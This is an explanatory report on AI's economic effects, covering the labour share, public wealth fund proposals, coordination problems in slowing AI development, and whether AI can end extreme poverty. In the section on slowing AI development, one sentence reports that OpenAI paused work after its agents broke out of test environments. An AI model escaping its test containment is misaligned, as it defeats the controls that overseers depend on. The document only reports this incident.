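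Many of AI's possible effects don't require robots. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, for example, concerns work that people do on a computer. If running one AI worker took a kilowatt, roughly the power of one leading chip with its cooling, the 17 GW at the AI sites in the IEA's count could run 17 million such workers around the clock. They would work as many hours as 71 million people on a 40-hour week. The one-kilowatt assumption is crude, because a large model needs several chips, though those chips can serve many users at once. Companies also already use much of this capacity to train models and answer chatbot users. Still, the estimate suggests that limited electricity alone won't protect office workers for long if AI becomes able to do their jobs.

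## Distribution of the gains and problems of coordination

Even if AI overcomes the bottlenecks and physical limits, the extra output may not reach most people. The owners of the machines collect the income from them, and everybody else depends on wages or on the state. A government can change how income is divided within its own borders. But holding down emissions or slowing a race to build more powerful AI usually requires several countries or companies to act together, and each may prefer to leave the effort to the others.

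### How output can double while wages fall

Suppose a country's output is 100 and its workers receive 60 per cent of it, roughly the labour share in rich countries. The owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, receive the other 40. AI then doubles output to 200 but cuts the labour share to 20 per cent. Total wages fall from 60 to 40, while capital income quadruples to 160. A tax of 12.5 per cent on capital income would raise enough to replace the 20 that workers lost, and the owners would still keep 140, three and a half times what they had before.

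Abundance and hardship can coexist in the same country, and political decisions determine how long the hardship lasts. The tax in this example only prevents a loss. To give workers 60 per cent of the larger economy, the government would have to tax capital income at 50 per cent.

| Output | Labour share | Wages | Tax on capital income that brings workers back to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% |
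| 200 | 20% | 40 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 6% |

The more the economy grows, the lower the tax needed to compensate workers. Compensation is hardest when AI replaces people without producing much more than they did. Acemoglu calls such inventions "so-so technologies", and automated telephone menus are an example. The calculation also assumes that the tax doesn't reduce investment or drive capital abroad.

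Korinek and Suh (2024) model how this could happen in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank work tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in new capital raises wages by making those workers more productive. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if task complexity has a limit and machines reach it. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the economy after such a collapse, when workers earn only as much as the computing power that could replace them, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. He argues that a small part of the new output would be enough to compensate workers, as in the last row of the table.

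Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a less bleak result in 2025. In his model, too, pay ends up tied to the value of the computing power needed to do a person's job, but it doesn't have to fall. The labour share still shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds an essential physical task that no machine can ever do. Output is then

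*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1 − β) × *P*^β

where *C* is thinking work, *P* is physical work and *A* is the level of technology. Workers keep the share β however much thinking machines do. If β is 0.3, they receive 60 when output reaches 200, exactly as much as before. But this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The formula fixes how income divides between the two kinds of work, and the protection disappears if robots learn the last task.

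Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, asks what the new output would be used for in any forecast that combines very fast growth with mass unemployment. People who have lost their income can't buy it. Its owners could put most of it into more data centres and robots, as many growth models assume. If they spent it on restaurants, nursing and private tuition instead, they would have to hire people, and wages would recover somewhat. Such a forecast therefore depends on the owners mostly wanting things that machines make.

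There is some evidence that AI is already pushing the labour share down. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a study of European regions that found such an effect. But a fall from 60 to 20 per cent would be far larger than any recorded in a rich country.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, makes one of the broadest proposals, which the company would probably have to help pay for. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns to every citizen. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI also wants higher taxes on the largest capital gains, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour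 week at full pay. Extra unemployment support would start automatically when certain indicators passed a threshold and end when conditions settled. OpenAI leaves it to politicians and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from.

That omission drew much of the criticism. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that the ideas were neither new nor wrong but lacked a way to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI thought it better than OpenAI's earlier documents, but pointed out that OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a political group that had campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI will push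 for its own proposals, though they don't show that a public fund would fail.

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes a more specific proposal from Altman to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company paid in new shares every year and the fund sold none, the public would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years and half after about 27 years.

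Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a first annual dividend of 5 per cent, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. A worker on $60,000 who lost a third of her pay would recover about $1,000 of the $20,000 she lost.

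But the payment would grow with the value of the companies. If their shares became ten times as valuable because AI had taken over much of the economy, the same dividend would be $10,000. Such a fund works like insurance because it pays little if AI disappoints and most if AI makes capital far more valuable than labour. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans now own 93 per cent of shares, so few other people have this insurance.

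Growiec and colleagues ask which assets such a fund should hold. They compare universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Developers can copy software onto any available chip, so the hardware becomes the scarce part. A fund holding only AI developers' shares would own the wrong assets, and a "token tax" on the use of AI models would raise less and less. The model describes a distant future, though, and largely leaves out monopoly power, which could keep developers' profits high for a long time. Growiec and colleagues also argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

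Alaska has run something similar since 1982. It invests part of its oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. A legal right to a share of the gains can therefore last for decades, but later politicians can still reduce it.

Some owners are voluntarily offering shares. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Musk says he intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX. These promises cover a small part of the companies' value, and the companies decide who benefits.

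Countries without large AI companies have smaller gains to share. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund. The government has not explained how it would finance one. It already attaches conditions to foreign investment, and Google has promised 600 million ringgit for water supply, about 1 per cent of its $15 billion investment. A country that hosts data centres can ask for contributions like this, but most of the profits still go to shareholders abroad.

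Even countries with AI companies may struggle to tax them, because capital moves abroad more easily than most workers do. Governments could limit this problem by basing a company's taxes on its sales in each country, which it can't easily relocate. They could also agree on a minimum rate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinational companies. In 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts, after the United States threatened to retaliate.

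### Why nobody acts when everyone would gain

Tax competition is a coordination problem because every country would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving it to the others. Suppose each of ten countries can take an action that costs it 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.2. If all ten act, each receives 10 × 0.2 = 2, for a net gain of 1. A country that acts alone receives only 0.2, for a net loss of 0.8.

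If the other nine countries acted, a country that stayed out would receive 1.8 and pay nothing, instead of gaining 1 by taking part. Each country is 0.8 better off doing nothing, whatever the others do, but if they all reason this way, none of them gains anything. Every country in this example understands the benefits, so better information wouldn't solve the problem.

A smaller group could still gain by acting together. If six countries did so, each would receive 1.2 for a cost of 1, though the four outsiders would get 1.2 for free. An agreement can hold if a member would lose more than 0.8 by leaving, through a fine, a tariff or the loss of future cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined.

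### When technology makes an agreement unnecessary

An optimist can answer that if AI makes the action cheap, it doesn't need to persuade ten governments. When the cost falls from 1 to 0.5, as few as three countries can gain by acting together, and at 0.3 two can. Below 0.2, every country gains by acting alone, so no agreement is needed.

Solar power is the best test of this argument and mostly supports it. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. It went from costing several times as much as power from fossil fuels to costing much less. Although no climate pledge required households and firms in Pakistan to buy solar panels, the country imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because buyers wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power.

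But somebody had to buy solar panels while they were expensive. Their price has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total ever installed has doubled. At that rate, an 80 per cent fall takes a little more than seven doublings, which makes the total about 150 times what it was at the start. Germany paid for an important part of this growth. From 2000 it guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, and electricity customers covered the cost. The simple example doesn't predict that Germany would do this without waiting for most other countries. Voters wanted clean energy, and politicians hoped to build up an industry, so the benefit to Germany looked larger than its share of the climate benefit.

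AI could shorten this period if better designs replaced some of the learning that came from building and installing panels. But cheap solar power gives the owner of a working coal plant little reason to close it. The optimistic argument is therefore strong where people are choosing between new products, but weaker where they have to give up something they already own.

### Can AI help people agree?

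Researchers have tested AI as a mediator, with some success. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe experiments with 5,734 participants. Small groups of people in Britain considered divisive political questions, and each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements to express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the best overall support. Participants criticised the chosen statement, and the AI revised it.

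Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also found the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Nobody had to give up money or power to accept a statement.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired about 1,600 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, an AI offered one person more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. That person's partner tended to rate the conversation more highly and show more respect for opposing views. The suggestions did not systematically change participants' positions on guns.

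Both experiments suggest that AI can reduce the misunderstanding and hostility that prevent some agreements, but neither tested what happens when people can profit from breaking an agreement. If an AI mediator persuaded all ten countries in the example to sign a treaty, each would still save 0.8 by ignoring it. AI might help more by making violations easier to detect, for example in satellite images, since countries can only punish violations they know about.

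### Attempts to slow AI development

An AI company that delays a model to make it safer loses customers, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. This coordination problem gets harder as AI improves, because a company gives up more by delaying a more valuable model. Progress in solar power had the opposite effect, making coordination easier.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was voluntary, so the company could drop it on its own, and did so in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

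In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These commitments let outsiders see more of what the companies are doing but don't oblige either to slow down. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is not legally binding. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it calls its most capable models for demanding technical work.

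The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also doesn't limit the pace of development. Companies have sometimes paused work on their own despite competitors' progress, as OpenAI did after its agents broke out of test environments.

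The United States and China agreed on less than the companies did, though an agreement between rival governments is harder to reach. At a summit in late September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". The American announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a warning or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

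Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel between the two countries to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital would qualify. Such a channel mainly prevents a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. Both sides benefit from that, so neither has much reason to cheat, which may be why they could agree on it.

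Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involvement" are open to interpretation, since even approving a machine's recommendation in seconds is a form of involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts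 to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports Xi's words as a general call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

None of these steps commits either country to slower development. Coordination may not be the only obstacle, because the people involved don't all want the same result. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In terms of the ten-country example, he seems to doubt that slowing down would bring much benefit even if every country did it. An enforcement mechanism can't settle that disagreement, although evidence about the risks might.

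Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent believes China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right, American companies could slow down for a while without losing their lead over China, but each would still risk losing customers to the others.

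## Can AI end poverty?

About 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). That amount is the bank's international poverty line, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The count is an estimate because many poor countries survey their households only every few years. The United Nations' *No poverty* (2026) gives a slightly higher number, 826 million.

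Around 60 per cent of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1950, according to a rough reconstruction in the World Bank's *Extreme Poverty*. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million today, largely because of growth in East and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. But the share has not fallen since 2019. If progress had continued at the pace of 2000–13, 243 million fewer people would be poor now. If growth continues at the past decade's rates, both the number and the share will be higher in 2030 than today.

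More than half of the extremely poor live in nine countries. The World Bank expects 87 per cent of them to live either in sub-Saharan Africa or in countries elsewhere with conflict or very weak institutions by 2030. Most of the earlier decline in extreme poverty came from countries such as China, which now have few extremely poor people. Further progress depends on places where growth has been slow or where fighting keeps interrupting it.

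For extreme poverty to fall below 1 per cent of humanity by 2046, the number of poor people would have to drop to about 95 million. The argument that AI will achieve this rests on four premises:

1. AI makes poor countries grow much faster.
2. Those countries have the complements that AI needs, such as electricity, phones, skills and local data.
3. The growth reaches the poorest people.
4. AI does not close the export industries through which poor countries have grown rich.

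### The optimistic case

Amodei makes the boldest version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he is most hopeful about health. Centrally run campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he thinks AI could plan better ones. New inventions could also make disease easier to control. A single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers repeated visits, and a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes could protect people whom no clinic reaches. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

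Amodei's economic forecast starts from East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. Officials there made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports, and Amodei thinks AI advisers could help other governments do as well or better. He adds another 10 per cent a year from the spread of new technology, which might reach poor countries through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did. In this "dream scenario" of 20 per cent annual growth, he calculates that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would come close to China's roughly $13,000 only at the end of his range.

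Adding the two halves probably counts some growth twice. East Asian countries grew quickly largely because they adopted foreign machines and methods, so their 10 per cent growth already includes much of what Amodei adds separately.

He is less confident that AI can fix economies than that it can invent things, because economies involve so many human constraints, such as corruption, which both causes poverty and results from it. He doesn't think governments will hand economic policy over to an AI, or that they should. He also worries that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised.

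The most quoted optimistic claim comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which says that AI can do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". In the foreword, this refers to bringing medical, legal, educational and farming advice to billions of people who now lack it, not to income growth. The press release, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), adds that this depends on governments acting quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

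The World Bank organises its analysis around AI's capabilities, the concentration of its supply, and the complements it needs, such as electricity and data in local languages. AI's capabilities are especially valuable where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the leading models and chips. Poor countries depend on these foreign suppliers, but they can adapt existing models without paying billions to build their own. The complements are weakest in the countries with the greatest shortage of experts. AI could therefore be worth more per user in a poor country and still do less for its economy, because fewer people can use it well.

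The growth forecast in the same publication is much more modest than its slogan. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. If that difference lasted twenty years, their economies would end up about 17 per cent larger than without AI. Advanced economies gain more, with growth rising from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent. Developing countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9, so they would catch up more slowly.

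### How fast incomes would have to grow

If income per person grows at a constant rate *g*, the number of years it takes to rise from one level to another is

ln(target income / starting income) / ln(1 + *g*)

A fivefold increase, from $2,000 to $10,000 a year, would take sub-Saharan Africa's average income most of the way to China's present level. Someone who lives on $1.50 a day needs only to double their income to reach the poverty line.

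| Annual growth per person | Years from $2,000 to $10,000 a year | Years from $1.50 to $3.00 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 162 | 70 |
| 2% | 81 | 35 |
| 4% | 41 | 18 |
| 7% | 24 | 10 |
| 10% | 17 | 7 |
| 20% | 9 | 4 |

In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists, found only 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 per cent a year for 25 years or more since 1950, including China, South Korea and Botswana. These figures are for total output, so income per person rose more slowly wherever the population was growing. China's economy, the largest on the list, grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978. Some small countries that found oil have grown by 20 per cent a year for several years running, as Guyana did from 2020 to 2024, after offshore production began.

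Amodei's dream scenario therefore has no precedent in a country without an oil boom, let alone across a continent. But ending extreme poverty requires far less growth. A person living on $1.50 a day in 2026 would reach $3.00 a day by 2046 if her income grew by 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that several Asian countries have exceeded for decades.

The World Bank's scenario would not lift her out of poverty by 2046 if her country is growing slowly. Suppose income per person there grows by 1 per cent a year and AI adds the full 0.8 percentage points. She would reach the line in 39 years instead of 70, which is still almost two decades after 2046. Even this assumes that the poorest countries gain as much from AI as the average developing country, which is unlikely while so few of their people use it.

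### Electricity, phones and local knowledge

AI is reaching poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did, but few people in low-income countries use it. According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. As a share of the whole population, adoption in low-income countries would be even lower, because many people there have no internet access.

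About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the international agencies that track access to energy. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of schools lack regular electricity and 68 per cent lack a consistent internet connection. An even more basic obstacle is that 89 per cent of ten-year-olds across the region can't read and understand a simple text.

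Developers can get around some of these gaps with what the World Bank calls small AI. A compact model can run on a phone without a connection, or a farmer can call a larger model from a basic handset and ask a question aloud. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than the government extension officers who advise farmers. A missing power line is therefore less of a barrier to giving advice than to running a factory. But people often need something physical to act on the advice, such as healthy seedlings, antibiotics or a road to market.

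AI tools also fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. An eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics had the wrong lighting. These faults are easier to fix than a failing electricity grid, but someone has to notice them first. In a World Bank survey of government agencies in poorer countries, more than half had no way to evaluate how well their AI performs.

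### What field trials have found

Some of the most promising results come from schools. In Ghana, researchers tested Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that sends exercises by text message, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Within each grade, the schools assigned some pupils to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, while the others had only their normal lessons. Rori's users gained 0.37 standard deviations more in mathematics, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. The World Bank equates this to nearly a year of learning, for as little as $5 per pupil. However, Rori's users spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the extra practice.

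World Bank researchers randomly assigned secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, to a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of pupils who had no extra lessons. The researchers estimated that the programme's overall learning gains equalled one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The estimate is so high partly because pupils there normally learn little in a year. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who were already doing well gained more than weaker ones.

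In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their performance by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. For a technology meant to help the poorest, that is worse than having no effect. Both groups asked for and received similar advice, so the difference seems to lie in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

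Weather forecasts are easier to use, because a farmer doesn't need to read or own a smartphone if someone can pass on the date. Fiona Burlig and colleagues worked in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana and randomly chose which ones would learn, weeks ahead, when the monsoon was likely to arrive. Farmers who heard that the rains would be better than they had expected spent up to a third more on their crops. Those who got bad news planted less, and some increased their net savings by as much as $560. The World Bank counts this as a success for AI, although the forecast came from a statistical method developed at a German climate institute, which is predictive AI and unrelated to chatbots. Sending one more forecast by text message costs almost nothing.

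AI has improved clinicians' decisions more clearly than patients' health. Penda Health, a Kenyan company, and OpenAI compared nearly 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups, though a real benefit would be hard to detect because most patients with minor illnesses recover anyway. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images raised the number of diabetic patients whom clinics could screen each day by nearly 40 per cent, but the benefit depends on whether those who need treatment get it. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its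 effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The trials give good reason to expect that cheap AI tools can improve schooling, farming and medicine in poor countries, but they don't show that these improvements would lift people out of poverty. An extra year of schooling typically raises earnings by about 10 per cent. If Rori's benefits lasted until adulthood and raised earnings by that much, a person who would have lived on $1.50 a day would live on $1.65, provided she found a job that paid more for better mathematics.

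### Whether growth reaches the poorest

Growth alone doesn't guarantee that poor people gain. After companies found oil off Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, the country's income per person became one of the highest in Africa, yet a 2006 household survey found about three-quarters of the population below the national poverty line. The oil industry employed few people, and a small elite controlled the revenue. China's growth, by contrast, gave hundreds of millions of farmers and factory workers a chance to earn more.

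Almost all poor households have only their own labour to rely on. Adults in these households are only 6 percentage points less likely to work than other adults, but they earn far less. The World Bank estimates that raising employment among working-age adults in poor households to 75 per cent would reduce extreme poverty by a fifth. Raising poor workers' earnings to those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut it by nearly half. AI would therefore help most by making smallholders and market traders more productive, which is what the Telangana forecasts and the Kenyan adviser were meant to do.

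Poor workers are also in little danger of losing their jobs to a chatbot. In low- and middle-income countries, generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs and assist people in another 16.2 per cent. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2 per cent. Four in five jobs in the poorer countries fall into neither group, mostly because they consist of physical work. AI is therefore unlikely to replace a farm labourer, but it also does little to help her.

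When firms adopt AI, the strongest tend to benefit most. In China, the biggest productivity gains went to companies that were already highly productive and located in regions with good digital networks and finance. The Kenyan trial found a similar pattern among very small businesses. This could change as AI tools improve, since better tools might not suggest advertising campaigns that a shop can't afford. Otis and colleagues used a 2023 model in the Kenyan trial, and nobody has shown whether current models would still harm the weaker businesses.

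War limits what even very good technology can do. A monsoon forecast is of little use to a farmer who has fled her land, and an AI tutor can't teach in a school that soldiers have occupied. So many of the remaining poor will live in fragile countries that, unless AI helps end or prevent conflicts, growth elsewhere will leave them behind.

### The export route

South Korea, China and Vietnam escaped poverty partly by selling richer countries goods made with cheap labour. Factories gave farm workers better-paid jobs, earned foreign currency and brought in machinery and know-how. India and the Philippines have similarly exported call-centre services, data processing and software. If machines did this work more cheaply, poor countries would lose their main advantage in world trade.

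In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse poor countries' gains of the past half century. AI tends to save on labour and natural resources, which are what these countries mostly sell, and winner-takes-all markets favour companies in rich countries. This argument is especially damaging to Amodei's forecast, because half of the 20 per cent growth he forecasts comes from repeating East Asia's growth, which relied on exports and cheap workers. AI powerful enough to advise a finance minister better than any human could may also make export-led growth, the minister's most successful strategy, obsolete.

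The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank reports that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large online freelance platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025, with the largest losses in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies find no measurable effect on outsourcing, and some suggest that AI could increase it by making foreign workers more productive. Freelance work is easier to cancel than a call-centre contract, so the platform's decline may be an early sign of wider losses or may be limited to small, separate tasks. In India, monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI have fallen since generative AI arrived, and beginners have suffered most.

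The extremely poor do not hold these jobs. A call-centre worker in Manila usually speaks good English and lives well above the $3.00 line. The greater danger is to countries such as Kenya and Ghana, which had hoped to follow the same path. They will need some way to create jobs, because about 330 million young people in sub-Saharan Africa will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, according to *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026).

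Manufacturing looks safer for now. Factory robots still handle cloth badly, which protects garment making, often the first export industry a poor country develops. Some developing countries are also gaining from the AI boom. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. None of these five is among the poorest countries, which lack the skills and reliable power needed to make servers or memory chips.

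In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that poor countries catch up because investors bring money and knowledge to underused workers, and that this no longer works if labour stops being scarce. Patel asked whether the hope was then simply philanthropy. Amodei replied that growth from within poor countries would be better, and suggested building data centres and starting AI-driven drug companies in Africa. He also said that growth would come easily with powerful AI, but distributing the benefits would be hard.

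Amodei's examples don't replace what Patel described. A large data centre costs billions of dollars but employs perhaps a few hundred people once running, while Bangladesh's garment industry employs about four million. A country could tax a data centre and spend the money on its poor, but it would be relying on redistribution rather than jobs. Amodei's answer works better for the transition period, when he expects people will still be founding companies and supervising AI systems.

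### What it would cost to pay people directly

Governments could also end most extreme poverty by giving poor people money. *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reducing the global rate to 1 per cent would cost $318 billion a year. That is 0.3 per cent of the world's output, or about 0.5 per cent of the output of OECD members, most of which are rich.

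The calculation begins with household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. A government can't see what each family consumes, so the researchers based payments only on things an official could check, such as what a house is made of. They trained statistical models to set payments for each kind of household, and aimed to close as much as possible of the gap between poor people's consumption and the poverty line. In the 23 countries, cutting poverty from 12 to 1 per cent would cost $170 billion a year. Paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line would cost about five times as much. The simpler method of giving every eligible household the same amount would cost $243 billion.

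These figures use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices. Cutting the poverty rate to 1 per cent under the present $3.00 line would cost 1.6 times as much in the 23 countries. If the same ratio held everywhere, the global cost would be about $510 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 per cent of world output. For comparison, the World Bank expects five American technology companies to invest about $775 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid for all purposes in 2024, and several, including the United States, have since cut aid substantially.

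Judging by these sums, the world mainly seems to lack money for the poor and the will to provide it. Sending cash to a phone requires no new scientific discovery. But better information could lower the cost. Sahoo and colleagues find that if officials knew exactly how poor each household was, the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost less than a fifth as much, or about $31 billion instead of $170 billion in the 23 countries. AI might save part of the difference by finding signs of poverty in satellite images or phone records. In Bangladesh, however, a system that used mobile-phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

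The estimate describes what is technically feasible, and several things could make it too low. Governments would have to pay every year, on top of existing programmes. Large inflows of foreign money could raise local prices in a poor country, or push up its exchange rate and hurt its exporters. Delivering cash in a war zone is dangerous, and armed groups may take a share. But recipients spend money with their neighbours, and studies of cash transfers have found that local economies expand as a result. The researchers leave that benefit out.

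Defenders of the growth argument reply that countries can afford transfers only when they get richer. This is true of a poor country's own budget. If raising everyone above the poverty line cost $100 a year per inhabitant, the government would need 5 per cent of national income if the average were $2,000, but only 1 per cent if it were $10,000. Fewer people would also need help by then. China and Brazil could support their remaining poor from their own taxes, while Malawi would need foreign help for a long time. If AI adds even one percentage point a year to Malawi's growth, the country will be able to manage without that help sooner.

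The reply is weaker for rich countries, which can already afford the transfers. Their incomes per person have more than doubled since 1970, but the share of national income they give in aid is much the same as it was then, at about a third of 1 per cent. If AI doubled their incomes again, giving the same share would double aid from its 2024 level to roughly $420 billion. That is still less than $510 billion, and it would also have to pay for everything else that aid now covers. The plans so far for sharing AI's profits are mostly domestic. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and Musk intends his SpaceX shares for American children.

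## Can AI solve climate change?

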